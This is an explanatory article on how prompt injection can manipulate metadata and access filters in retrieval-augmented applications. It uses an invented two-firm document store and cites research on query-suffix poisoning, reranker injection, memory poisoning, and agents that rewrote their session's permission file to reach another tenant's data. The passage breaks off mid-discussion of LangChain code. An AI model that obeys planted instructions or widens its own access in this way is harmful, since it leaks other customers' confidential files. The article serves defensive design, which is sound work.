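# Prompt-based manipulation of metadata and access filters in retrieval-augmented language model applications

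## How document retrieval, metadata and access filters work

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages from a document store and places them in a language model's input before the model answers a question. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. A model's knowledge stops growing when its training ends, and it does not include a company's private files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes RAG as the default way to supply this missing information, partly because retraining a model is costly and often impossible for its users.

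Many document stores serve readers with different access rights. A company may keep its staff handbook and pay reviews in one place, and a software supplier may hold many customers' files in one system. To keep these documents separate, applications label them by attributes such as client, audience or date, and search only those with matching labels. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026), a paper on access control in RAG, lists this as a common method. But the labels and search conditions are ordinary data, and in some designs, text typed by a user or hidden in a document can change them, causing the application to fetch documents it should not.

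### From document to answer

Before any question arrives, a RAG application first splits each document into chunks, the passages that it stores, labels and fetches as single units. Chunk length is configurable. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to that company's document-search service, gives a default of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbouring chunks. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant RAG with Amazon Bedrock and Verified Permissions*, a design from Amazon's cloud-computing division, has a default of 300 tokens with an overlap of 20%. Overlap reduces the context lost when a boundary falls in the middle of a thought.

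The system next stores structured labels, called metadata, with each chunk. In the typical form used by *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), each unit of retrieval pairs a piece of text with a flat list of keys and values. Common entries include headings, timestamps and authorship. Often a program derives the labels. In the AWS design, it takes them from the folder the file was uploaded to, so a report under `docs/dept-a/` gets the label `department: dept-a`. OpenAI's service attaches labels to whole files. A file of staff rules with a confidential appendix on salaries would therefore carry one set of labels, and a filter on those labels could not separate the appendix from the rules.

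Software then computes an embedding for each chunk. This is a list of numbers that places the text as a point in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, give 768 and 1,024 as common lengths for the list. The usual measure of closeness between a question's embedding q and a chunk's embedding v is the cosine of the angle between them:

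similarity(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge.

When a question arrives, the application embeds it with the same model and searches for the most similar chunks. Some applications first rewrite the question as a shorter query. OpenAI illustrates the search with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65%, while a sentence about eating a delicious moon cake shares several and scores 28%. The search returns only the best matches, by default up to ten in OpenAI's service. Amazon's service returns up to five by default, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*.

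The application now assembles the prompt, the text that the model will receive. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a simple version in its experiments. A program joined the top five chunks, put them under the line "Based on the following context, answer the question", added the question and sent the result to GPT-5. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also including each passage's source and date. Finally, the model generates an answer from the prompt. Anything in the prompt may appear in the answer, so a permission check has to come before the prompt is complete.

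### A store with six chunks

All the examples use a small invented document store. Two firms, A and B, use the same application, and their documents share one index. Each firm is a tenant, meaning a customer or organisation that shares a system with others but whose data must stay separate from theirs.

| Chunk | Tenant | Audience | Year | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | staff | 2025 | leave policy |
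| 2 | A | staff | 2026 | leave policy |
| 3 | A | managers | 2026 | pay review |
| 4 | B | staff | 2026 | leave policy |
| 5 | B | managers | 2026 | merger plan |
| 6 | A | staff | 2026 | supplier's letter containing hidden instructions |

Ana is on the staff of firm A and may read chunks 1, 2 and 6. Ben advises both firms and may read all six.

### Why similarity carries no information about permission

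Suppose Ana asks for the 2026 leave policy and the application searches by similarity alone. Chunks 1, 2 and 4 are all leave policies that may differ in little more than a few numbers, so all three will score high, and firm B's policy will come first if its wording is closest to her question. The score is calculated only from the question and the chunk, so a stricter threshold or a better embedding model can't make it reflect Ana's access rights. Some systems add the labels to the text before embedding it to improve the search, which changes the scores but doesn't exclude any chunks.

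Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, state what a secure search has to return instead:

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here D is the whole collection, d a document in it, q the question, u the user and θ a minimum score. P is the access policy, a rule that returns permit or deny for each pair of user and document. A document must score at least θ, and P must permit it. For Ana, P permits chunks 1, 2 and 6 and denies the other three, however well they score.

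Arceo and Narsing also tested the permission check on a store of 300 synthetic documents, 100 each for a finance, an engineering and a legal tenant. They ran 300 searches in which a user of one tenant looked for another tenant's material. Without the check, 98 to 100% of these searches returned at least one chunk that the user had no right to see, compared with none when the check was applied.

The first figure comes from deliberate probes, and a search that ranks by relevance is supposed to find what the query describes. It does not estimate how often ordinary questions retrieve another tenant's documents. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, which made the tenants' documents about 95% similar to one another, unchecked retrieval leaked on 52% of queries. The zero depends on three assumptions that Arceo and Narsing make: the login system assigns each user to the right tenant, ownership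 labels never change after the system takes a document in, and the database applies its filters faithfully. An attacker who can break one of these assumptions gets past the check even though the check itself is working correctly.

### One filter, two purposes

Applications usually implement the policy as a filter, which is a condition on metadata. An older use of filters is to narrow a search to what the question is about. Amanbayev and colleagues give the examples of a medical search limited to patients in a certain age range and a legal search limited to one jurisdiction. A mistake in this kind of filter, called a relevance filter, makes the answer worse. An access filter limits a search to what the user may read, so a mistake in it discloses data.

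The correct filter for Ana's question contains both:

`tenant = "A" AND audience = "staff" AND year = 2026`

The first two conditions are the access filter, and on their own they leave chunks 1, 2 and 6. The third is a relevance filter, which removes last year's policy. Together they leave chunks 2 and 6. Taking out one condition at a time shows how differently the errors turn out:

| Condition missing | Chunks left | Consequence for Ana's search |
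|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 6 | correct |
| `year = 2026` | 1, 2, 6 | the answer may quote the 2025 policy |
| `tenant = "A"` | 2, 4, 6 | firm B's leave policy is open to Ana |
| `audience = "staff"` | 2, 3, 6 | the managers' pay review is open to Ana |

With the full filter in place, the search ranks the two remaining chunks by similarity and puts chunk 2 first. The supplier's letter in chunk 6 has little to do with leave, but a search for the five best matches will return both chunks unless the application sets a minimum score. An application can apply its filter before or during the search (pre-filtering) or to the results afterwards (post-filtering). *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defences, concludes that late access checks are far riskier than early ones.

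Many search services take metadata conditions and access conditions in the same field of a request. Azure AI Search allows one filter per search operation, according to Microsoft's *Filters in keyword search*. That filter may contain a category the user picked from a menu, or the security ID of the person asking. Microsoft's *Security filters for trimming results in Azure AI Search* describes the access version as "a regular OData filter", written in the service's general filter syntax. The user or group identity inside it "is just a string". With this method, the search service does not verify that the string belongs to the person who sent the question, so the application must establish the caller's identity and write it into the filter correctly.

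Amazon's documentation uses metadata filters both to improve relevance and to control access. The guide to configuring queries describes filtering by genre or date of last change to get more relevant results. In the design for departments, the filter is the access control. A permission service decides which departments' documents a user may see, and a program turns that decision into a metadata filter on the retrieval request. AWS warns that if this program failed open, letting searches through without the proper restriction, it would expose documents from other groups. OpenAI's service has the same arrangement, and OpenAI's *Search vector store* documents a single optional filter argument in the search request.

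This shared slot is the main cause of the problem. An application has good reason to let the question shape the relevance conditions, since a question about 2026 should produce `year = 2026`. AWS offers a setting that derives filters from the query automatically, and its *KnowledgeBaseVectorSearchConfiguration* places that setting in the same configuration object as the explicit filter. But the access condition `tenant = "A"` has the same form as `year = 2026`, so a component that can write the relevance condition can often write the access condition too, and nothing in the syntax marks the access condition as off limits.

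Microsoft also documents a newer method in which the search engine builds the access filter from stored permissions, so the application doesn't have to include it in the query. Other systems keep a separate index for each group of readers. In designs like these, the only harm a wrong relevance filter can do is give Ana a poor answer, as long as the underlying permissions are correct.

### Entitlement and task scope

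A user's entitlement is everything the user may read once authenticated. Ana is entitled to chunks {1, 2, 6} and Ben to all six. Ben is now working on a task for firm A that needs only chunks {1, 2, 3, 6}, and this smaller set is Ben's task scope. Firm B's leave policy and merger plan are within Ben's entitlement but outside this task scope.

If P encodes only the entitlement, the condition for secure retrieval does not capture the difference. P(Ben, 5) is permit, so a search can retrieve the merger plan while Ben drafts a memo for firm A and still satisfy the condition. Ben is allowed to see the plan, but harm occurs if its contents end up in the memo and firm A reads them.

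Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, describe this gap in systems where a language model chooses which tenant's data to request and the service checks only that the user is entitled to that tenant. They write the entitlement of a user p as a set of tenants, E(p). One successful attack can then reach all the data of every tenant in E(p), whichever tenant the user was working for. In the hotel system they studied, most users had a small scope, but operators of hotel portfolios had much larger ones, and an attack on an operator's session could reach every property in the portfolio. The AWS design has a comparable role, a leadership group whose members may query all departments. The same attack on a user like Ana, who has rights to only one firm, would reach much less data.

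### Prompt injection

The attack Baig and colleagues mean is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in retrieved content. It works because a model receives instructions and data through one channel. In the prompt described earlier, the developer's instruction, the five chunks and the user's question form one continuous text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts to obey and which only to read.

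Ana could attempt direct injection by typing a request for the model to ignore the limits on what it may look up. Chunk 6 is an example of indirect injection. Baig and colleagues list supplier PDFs, incoming email and support tickets as routes for indirect injection, since each contains text written by an outsider that the model will later process. The supplier can do this without an account on firm A's system and without Ana knowing that the instructions are there.

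The access filter correctly lets chunk 6 through, because Ana is allowed to read the letter and the filter checks only permissions, not content. What the hidden instructions can then affect depends on which steps of the pipeline use the model's output.

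## Which parts of the pipeline the language model can influence

Most of a RAG application is ordinary code, and the language model affects a step only if that code uses the model's output there. In the simplest design, the model only writes the answer. Many applications also use a model to prepare the search, reorder the results or decide whether to search again. In those applications, anyone who can shape the model's output has some influence over retrieval.

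Users can shape the language model's output through their questions, and outsiders can shape it through documents. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) marks two boundaries that a hostile document crosses. It crosses the first when the system ingests it, and may then stay in storage for a long time. It crosses the second when the application copies a retrieved passage from it into the prompt. The document can influence a later step only if that step uses model output produced after a crossing.

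### The components in order

Apart from answer writing, every use of model output in this table is optional, because an application can do the same job with ordinary code or skip it.

| Component | Model output it may use | Who can shape that output | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label extraction at ingestion | labels for a chunk | the document's author | which filters the chunk matches |
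| Query rewriting | the search text | the user; authors of text in earlier turns | ranking |
| Choice of collection | names of the indexes to search | the user | which documents the search covers |
| Filter generation | fields, operators and values | the user | which chunks are candidates |
| Tool arguments | search text, tenant, number of results | the user; authors of documents fetched earlier | which chunks come back, and how many |
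| Reranking | an order for the candidates | the user; authors of the candidates | which candidates enter the prompt |
| Answer writing | the answer | the user; authors of the retrieved chunks | what the user reads |
| Conversation memory | saved facts and summaries | anyone whose text was in an earlier prompt | later prompts, and any step that uses them |
| Cache | stored answers | anyone who shaped the original answer | what a later user reads |

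The AWS design described earlier takes each document's department label from the upload folder at ingestion, so no model is involved in labeling. If a model instead reads the document and proposes the label, the document's author can influence who can later find it.

A query rewriter has a narrower effect. It outputs search text, so a manipulated rewrite changes the chunks' similarity scores but can't remove a condition from a filter that another program writes.

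An agent's choice of collection can determine which documents a user gets access to. Weaviate's *Query Agent*, a database company's guide to its search service, describes an agent that picks the collections, filters, sort order and type of search for each question. The developer lists the collections it can choose from. In one setup example, the list has four collections, covering online shopping, brands, weather and financial contracts. If every user may read all four, a bad choice only makes the answer worse. But some applications keep a separate collection for each group of readers, so the list has to differ from user to user.

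The model has the most direct influence when it generates the filter. AWS's *ImplicitFilterConfiguration* documents the automatic setting mentioned earlier, in which "a model generates a metadata filter based on the prompt". The developer lists between 1 and 25 metadata attributes that the filter can use. Leaving `tenant` off this list keeps the model from writing a condition on it, but another program still has to add the condition `tenant = "A"` to Ana's search.

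When the model calls search as a tool, it supplies the arguments. Baig and colleagues point out that these values depend on everything in the model's context, including anything it has already retrieved. One argument may be the number of results. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, has an option that lets the question determine how many documents its search component fetches. If code has already restricted Ana's search to chunks 1, 2 and 6, a request for a hundred results returns only those three. With no access filter, a request for one result exposes at most one forbidden chunk, and a request for six returns all six chunks in the store.

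### Reranking

A reranker reorders the initial search results, and the application passes the top few to the model that writes the answer. If the reranker is itself a language model, it can follow instructions hidden in the results it reads. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* describes an attack in which a document contains an instruction to name that document as the most relevant.

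In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far such documents get. They applied seven attacks to product descriptions in a shopping search, where Qwen3-8B reranked the first ten results and recommended three products from the top five. When they placed an altered description in tenth position, the four attacks written in ordinary language moved it to an average position of about 3.25. The other three, which used computer-optimised strings of tokens, moved it only to seventh or eighth.

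But the placement was artificial, because an altered document must first be retrieved, and the alteration can make it a worse match for the question. When Yin and colleagues indexed the altered documents and ran the full search, about a fifth of those that had originally ranked tenth no longer reached the reranker. The rate was lowest for the attack with a fixed block of override instructions, where only 59% reached the reranker. Measurements that start with the hostile document already in the prompt therefore overstate the danger.

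A reranker need not be a general-purpose language model. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) tested a small ranking model, MiniLM, and found that rerankers trained only on harmless data weaken most existing poisoning attacks. It also presents a stronger attack designed to get past them.

None of this adds a chunk to the candidates. Yin and colleagues define a reranker's output as a reordering of the n results it received, so if the access filter ran first, every possible ordering contains only permitted chunks. If the filter runs after the reranker, a language model reads forbidden chunks, and their contents can influence which permitted chunks remain. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends enforcing access before the vector search where possible, so that a document the user can't read has no influence on that user's results.

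### Memory and caches

Memory carries model output from one request to another. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. The attack takes effect on Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The stored text can then change the agent's plan, or the agent can follow a correct plan but pay the wrong account.

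Information can also get around an access filter through memory, without any attack. Suppose the application saves a summary of Ben's conversation about firm B's merger plan in a memory that all users share. The summary is stored separately from chunk 5 and lacks its labels, so a filter on the document store has no effect on it. The *Lifecycle* survey recommends limiting memory by user, organisation, task and time.

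A semantic cache saves answers for reuse. As *LaCache* (2026) describes it, the server compares a new question with earlier ones and, if one is similar enough, returns the earlier answer without running the model. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) presents an automated attack that creates false matches, with an 86% hit rate in replacing responses. *LaCache* offers a defence against such collisions, but stopping false matches would not help if the two firms shared one cache and Ana's question truly resembled one of Ben's. If the application checks the cache before retrieval, Ana gets Ben's answer without a search, so no filter is applied.

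### An exact test

The table shows where the model has influence, but not whether that influence can lead to disclosure. A stricter test is to hold the authenticated user and the stored labels fixed and allow the model to output anything.

Let E(u) be the set of chunks that user u is entitled to read. For a question q and a model output m, let Get(u, q, m) be the chunks whose contents the application releases into u's session, whether in a prompt, a tool result or an answer. If the model runs several times, m includes the outputs of all the runs. The reachable set is the union over every possible question and output:

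Reach(u) = ⋃ Get(u, q, m), over all q and m

The access filter is out of the model's reach only if Reach(u) ⊆ E(u).

This is scope confinement, a property that Baig and colleagues define for database rows, applied here to chunks. Their version covers every sequence of tool calls in a user's session, including those an attacker chooses. They assume the attacker controls the model completely, so the result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists injection.

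Ana is entitled to {1, 2, 6}. Her reachable set depends on which parts of the filter the model controls:

| Design | What the model chooses | Reach(Ana) | Within Ana's entitlement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fixes `tenant = "A"` and `audience = "staff"` | search text | {1, 2, 6} | yes |
| The model writes the whole filter | every condition | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | no |
| A tool takes any tenant as an argument; code fixes `audience = "staff"` | search text and tenant | {1, 2, 4, 6} | no |
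| The same tool, but code rejects tenants that Ana has no rights to | search text and tenant | {1, 2, 6} | yes |

The design with a model-written filter may work perfectly in ordinary use. But even if the model wrote the correct filter for a thousand questions like Ana's, Reach(Ana) would still contain the merger plan, because the model could write a filter that admits it. Baig and colleagues say that passing n trials puts a bound on the failure rate but doesn't show that failure is impossible.

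The test is deliberately pessimistic. It rejects designs that might never leak in practice, and it does not estimate how often a failing design would leak. Measuring the error rate is more useful than this test for a relevance filter. But for an access filter, a low measured rate is weak reassurance, because an attacker can keep trying and a model update can change the rate.

The design must pass for every user. If the model writes Ben's whole filter, Reach(Ben) is all six chunks, and Ben is entitled to all six, so the design passes for him even though the model controls every condition. Testing with an administrator's account could therefore miss the fault. Tests with the users who have the narrowest rights are the most revealing.

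A design can also meet the condition for E(Ben) but fail it when the task scope replaces E(Ben). For example, if the tool checks Ben's rights and then accepts either firm as its tenant argument, the model can obtain chunks 4 and 5 during Ben's task for firm A. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that scope confinement has the same limit, because it does not restrict which of a user's tenants the agent may act for in a session.

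Get must include every route to the data, not only the search tool. In Baig and colleagues' experiment with tenant arguments, some agents obtained another tenant's data by rewriting the file that held their session's permissions, although the search tool never accepted a call naming that tenant. A shared cache, an unfiltered memory or a second database tool would also enlarge Reach(u).

The test holds the stored labels fixed because it concerns the filter. If a model wrongly labels the pay review in chunk 3 as a staff document, even a filter fixed by code will pass it to Ana. Someone who worked out E(Ana) from the same wrong label would not notice the error.

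### Single-pass and multi-step retrieval

The route from a hidden instruction to a filter depends on whether the model runs again after the document arrives. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, divide the basic pipeline into a retrieval phase, which gathers the documents, and a generation phase, which produces the answer from them. *QAgent* (2025), a paper on search agents, writes this as

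Â = G(q, R(q))

where R(q) is the set of documents retrieved for question q, G is the model and Â is its answer. The documents appear only as an input to G, after R has finished.

*Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026) describes a working prototype of this kind at the Rubin Observatory. The prototype runs each query through retrieval and generation once and can't reformulate it. If Ana used such a system with a filter fixed by code, the supplier's letter in chunk 6 could make the answer false or put a misleading link in it. The letter couldn't change the filter, because the search would be over before the model read it.

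The same timing partly protects a single-pass system in which a model writes the filter. The model writes it from Ana's question before any document arrives, so the supplier could not manipulate it through the letter. Ana could still do so by typing an instruction, and Reach(Ana) is still the whole store.

An agent works in a loop. In *QAgent*'s notation it chooses each action by

a_t ~ π(· | s_{<t})

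where π is the model's policy and s_{<t} contains the question, the earlier actions, the retrieved documents and the reasoning so far. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) prints the prompt from one such system. It includes a field for previous tool results, and tells the model that it can rewrite the query and search again if the documents could be better. A retrieved document is thus part of the input from which the model writes the next search.

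Suppose Ana asks an agent to check a supplier's delivery terms, and the agent writes its own filters. Its first search is correctly limited to firm A's staff documents and returns chunk 6, which contains hidden text claiming that the terms appear in firm B's managers' documents. The agent then writes a second filter with `tenant = "B"` and `audience = "managers"`, and the search returns the merger plan. Both searches ran as requested, and Ana typed nothing hostile. If code fixed the access conditions, the same letter could still cause the agent to waste its second search, but Reach(Ana) would not grow.

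A system that searches once per question can still become multi-step over a conversation. If the answer to Ana's first question repeats text from chunk 6, and a model uses the conversation so far to write the next search, the letter can influence that search. The filter's exposure therefore depends on all the text the model has received during the session, including any text from memory.

One way to break the loop is to have the agent plan every step before it reads anything. Girrens and Wang's system calls its planner once per query, before any tool runs, and never shows it tool results or the contents of stored items, so a retrieved document can't add, remove or reorder steps. The document may still supply a value that a planned step uses, such as a tenant name copied into a search argument. The system therefore also tracks which values come from untrusted sources and rejects plans that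 pass them to sensitive actions.

On the AgentDojo benchmark with the checks on, attacks succeeded in none of the single-query tasks and in 0.2% of tasks in a version with several linked queries. When there was no attack, the checks reduced the share of single-query tasks that the agent completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside information.

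### Changing the ranking without changing the filter

An attacker can also influence retrieval by adding text to the question, which changes its embedding and therefore the scores and order of the chunks. However, only a change to the filter can admit a chunk that the filter excluded.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIDP-Attack*, studied an attack that adds text to both the document store and users' questions. The attacker picks a target question and a false answer, then plants five passages in the store that begin with the target question and support the false answer. The attacker also adds a fixed suffix to every user's question on its way to the system, for instance through a compromised browser plugin or proxy server. The suffix is an instruction to ignore what came before, followed by the target question. It moves the whole query's embedding towards the planted passages, whatever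 the user asked, and then acts as an instruction to the model to answer the target question.

The attack worked on nearly every query. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, seven of eight models gave the exact false answer every time, and the eighth did so 96% of the time. An earlier attack that planted passages without changing the query succeeded 80 to 100% of the time on the same dataset, but its attacker had to know the user's question in advance. Wang and colleagues' figures cover many user questions, but only one fixed target question and false answer per dataset.

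They also measured the share of search results that were planted passages. With five passages planted and five results returned, it was 99% on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA and 84% on MS MARCO. On MS MARCO, planting one passage instead of five cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 30%. Fetching more passages could also weaken the attack. For one model on MS MARCO, the success rate fell from 97% with five results to 82% with ten.

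The researchers tested the suffix on a clean store, with no planted passages, and compared the results with those from the same injection without retrieval. They counted a response as steered if it contained the false answer or even one significant word from the target question. On Natural Questions, retrieval raised this rate from 0 to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0 to 68% for Qwen2 7B, but only to 2% for Qwen2.5 7B. On HotpotQA, retrieval lowered the rate for Qwen2 7B from 74% to 41%. The suffix can therefore change what a system retrieves and talks about without any poisoned documents, but the effect varies widely between models, and counting one matching word as success is a loose measure.

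Wang and colleagues' pipeline searches by similarity alone, so no step in the attack changes a filter. With Ana's access filter in place, a suffix about delivery terms could rank the supplier's letter above the leave policy. A suffix about mergers would raise chunk 5's similarity score just as effectively, but the filter would still exclude it. Removing the tenant and audience conditions would make chunk 5 a candidate without changing its score.

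As long as the filter works, the attack therefore threatens the accuracy of Ana's answer more than the secrecy of firm B's files. The planted passages would also need labels that Ana's filter accepts. In an agent, the added text may affect more than one search. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes search agents that include the original question in every retrieval request, so text added to the question influences each search even as the agent writes new queries.

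Attackers can also use metadata to manipulate ranking. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) attacked systems that retrieve images together with text by changing only the text metadata. The changes moved the entries closer to the target questions in the embedding space, so the attack worked through similarity and did not depend on a metadata filter.

We can therefore learn little about filters from published attack rates. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attack papers by where each attack first acts. It places 42 under poisoning of stored knowledge, including PIDP, and only five under manipulation of retrieval. All five alter the query or the retriever, and none rewrites a metadata filter.

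## Filters and database queries written by the model

Few attack papers have studied metadata filters. Researchers trying to improve search results have tested how accurately language models write these filters, but they assumed cooperative users. The closest evidence on hostile users comes from applications in which the model writes the whole database query, including any condition that limits access.

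### From a question to a filter

LangChain calls the technique self-querying retrieval. The developer describes the documents in a short phrase and gives the name, type and description of each metadata field that the model may filter on. LangChain's *How to do "self-querying" retrieval* uses a set of film summaries, in which `year` is an integer described as "The year the movie was released".

LangChain puts these descriptions into a prompt along with the user's question. The model has to return a search string, which the application will compare with the documents' text, and a filter. The filter consists of comparisons in the form `comp(attr, val)`, which the model can join with `and`, `or` and `not`. The guide's prompt allows ten comparators, among them `eq` (equal to), `gt` (greater than) and `in` (contained in a list). Conditions that go into the filter should stay out of the search string.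 For Ana's question, "What is the 2026 leave policy?", a good reply would be:

- search string: `leave policy`
- filter: `eq("year", 2026)`

Ordinary code then processes the model's reply. A parser turns it into a structured object, and a translator converts that object into the syntax of the application's database. Databases support different operators, so by default LangChain takes the list of permitted ones from the translator, as shown by the source code on Supermodel's documentation page *from_llm()*. MongoDB, a database company, publishes a translator for LangChain that permits eight comparators plus `and` and `or`, but doesn't support `not`. It turns Ana's filter into `{"year": {"$eq": 2026}}`.

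MongoDB's translator checks a filter's operators against its list of supported ones. It converts dates but otherwise copies field names and values unchanged, so it handles `tenant = "B"` the same way as `year = 2026`. This kind of check catches some filters that the database could not run, but it has no information about which user made the request.

The prompt also includes an instruction to add filters only as needed and to return `NO_FILTER` if none applies. This is sensible for a relevance filter, but a model can follow it correctly and still leave out the access conditions. Ana's question includes a year and a subject but not her employer or role, so the correct filter is `year = 2026`, which on its own admits chunks 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Ana's access rights come from her login. A developer could copy them into the prompt, but they would then reach the database only if the model copied them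 into the filter.

### How accurate the filters are

Poliakov and Shvai (2024), in *Multi-Meta-RAG*, tested an early form of this method on questions that need evidence from several news articles. The questions usually name the publications, as in "Did Engadget report a discount before The Verge did?", but a plain similarity search often returned articles from other publications. Poliakov and Shvai had GPT-3.5 write a filter on source and publication date, using a prompt that listed the publications and gave three worked examples. Writing the filter took an average of 0.7 seconds per question.

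The filter raised the share of the relevant evidence that appeared in the top four chunks from 66% to 79% with one embedding model and from 67% to 77% with another. Answer accuracy rose from 47% to 61% with Google's PaLM. With GPT-4, it rose from 56% to 61% according to the results table, although the paper's text gives 63%. The scoring was lenient because an answer counted as correct if any word in it appeared in the reference answer.

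All three examples in the prompt used the operator `$in`, which selects items on a list. The model still correctly wrote `$nin`, which excludes them, for a question about someone whom publications "but not TechCrunch" had compared to a financial icon. It also sometimes wrote "before" and "after" conditions for dates, which Poliakov and Shvai decided not to use because they were rare. The examples in a prompt do not limit what the model can write, so a developer who wants to rule out an operator has to reject it in the code that receives the filter.

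In *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems*, Požarnik Vavken, Eftimov and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated filters on a Slovenian database of over 32,000 foods. They wrote 50 easy, 50 medium and 50 hard questions. Easy questions had one or two conditions, such as fish with less than 5 g of sugar. Medium questions generally had three or four, sometimes with alternatives or ranges. Hard questions required comparing two fields or adding them up, such as finding chicken products that contain more protein than cholesterol. The filter language of Chroma, the open-source database they used, cannot express such conditions.

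They ran four models five times at each of three similarity thresholds and scored the retrieved foods by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of retrieved foods that were correct, and recall is the share of correct foods that the search retrieved. All four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Medium 3) scored 0.999 on the easy questions, between 0.990 and 1.000 on the medium ones, and between 0.37 and 0.45 on the hard ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but a newer model would face the same gap in the filter language. Newer models are also not always better, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did noticeably worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash in preliminary tests.

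These scores are excellent for a relevance filter, but F1 doesn't measure safety, because a missing food and an extra food both lower it. A test of access filters would need to count only the chunks wrongly let in when users are trying to cause that error.

Applications can also get much of the benefit of metadata without a model-written filter. In *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering*, Dadopoulos, Ladas and colleagues (2025) used metadata in several ways to search company filings, including having a model narrow down the files before the search. Their largest gains came from embedding each chunk's metadata with its text, which affects only how chunks are ranked, although their best design also kept the file selection.

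### Loosening a filter that fails

If the model's filter contained a syntax error or named a field that didn't exist, the food-search program prompted the model for a simpler filter on the food group alone. If that failed too, the program searched all 32,000 foods by similarity without a filter and kept only results above a threshold. This is reasonable for a question about food, because the user gets some less relevant results instead of an error message.

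When a filter's conditions are joined by AND, removing one either enlarges the set of candidates or leaves it unchanged. If the condition filtered for relevance, the user is allowed to read any added chunks but probably doesn't need them, whereas removing an access condition can let in chunks the user isn't allowed to read.

Suppose Ana's application uses the same fallback, and the model misspells a field name on its first attempt:

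| Attempt | Model's filter | Chunks if the model writes every condition | Chunks if code adds the access filter each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, if it had worked | all three conditions | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| Simplified | `year = 2026` | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 6 |
| No filter | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 6 |

In the last column, the fallback works as its designers intended. Ana may see last year's policy, but nothing from firm B and nothing meant for managers. For this, the application has to keep the two filters separate and loosen only the relevance filter. If it can't build the access filter, it should return no documents.

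A user can trigger the fallback without attacking the system. Požarnik Vavken and colleagues wrote their hard questions partly to test it, and a nutritionist might well ask some of them. A user who noticed that hard questions brought back a wider range of documents could ask them on purpose, without typing any instruction to the model or mentioning firm B.

Automatic repairs need the same care. LangChain lists a function described as "Fix invalid filter directive". Correcting a misspelled field name keeps the condition in force, but deleting the faulty comparison loosens the filter. The fallback helps only with malformed filters. If the model writes `tenant = "B"` for Ana, the filter is valid and the database runs it without an error.

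### Three ways to combine two filters

An application can keep a fixed access filter and let the model add its own. Which chunks can be retrieved then depends on how the code combines the two filters. Let A be the set of chunks that the fixed filter allows and M the set that the model's filter allows. For Ana, A = {1, 2, 6}. If the model writes `year = 2026`, M = {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}.

| Rule | Candidates | For Ana's question | Reach(Ana) over all model outputs |
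|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A ∩ M | {2, 6} | {1, 2, 6} |
| Model's filter replaces the fixed one | M | {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | all six |
| OR | A ∪ M | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | all six |

AND is safe whatever the model writes, because A ∩ M is always a subset of A. If someone tricks the model into writing `tenant = "B"`, then M = {4, 5}, which doesn't overlap with A, so the search returns no chunks.

Under the other two rules, Ana's ordinary question is enough for the pay review and the merger plan to become candidates. The model has made no mistake. Its filter doesn't mention a tenant, so removing `tenant` from the list of fields the model may use would not help. A condition on the year alone displaces the access filter. OR also brings back the 2025 policy in chunk 1, which the relevance filter was meant to exclude.

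The AND rule works only if the code treats the model's filter as a single unit. Suppose Ana wants to compare two years and the model writes `year = 2025 OR year = 2026`. A program that simply pastes this onto the end of the access filter gets:

`tenant = "A" AND audience = "staff" AND year = 2025 OR year = 2026`

In SQL and many other query languages, AND takes precedence over OR. The database therefore returns firm A's staff documents from 2025, plus everything from 2026, which amounts to all six chunks. Putting brackets around the model's part brings the result back to {1, 2, 6}. Combining the filters as structured objects is safer, because an unescaped value can break out of brackets in plain text.

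### What LangChain, LlamaIndex and Amazon Bedrock do

The JavaScript version of LangChain supports all three rules. In LangChain's *Self-querying* guide, the developer supplies a default filter and sets `mergeFiltersOperator` to `"and"`, `"or"` or `"replace"`. The guide's example uses `"and"` to keep a search within animated films. The guide describes the default filter as something to use "in combination with or as a fallback to the generated query". A fallback makes sense for a film genre, which a user may want to override, but not for a tenant filter, which users must not be able to override.

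The Python version has worked differently. In the 2023 source code, LangChain merges the developer's search arguments with the model's in one line:

`search_kwargs = {**self.search_kwargs, **new_kwargs}`

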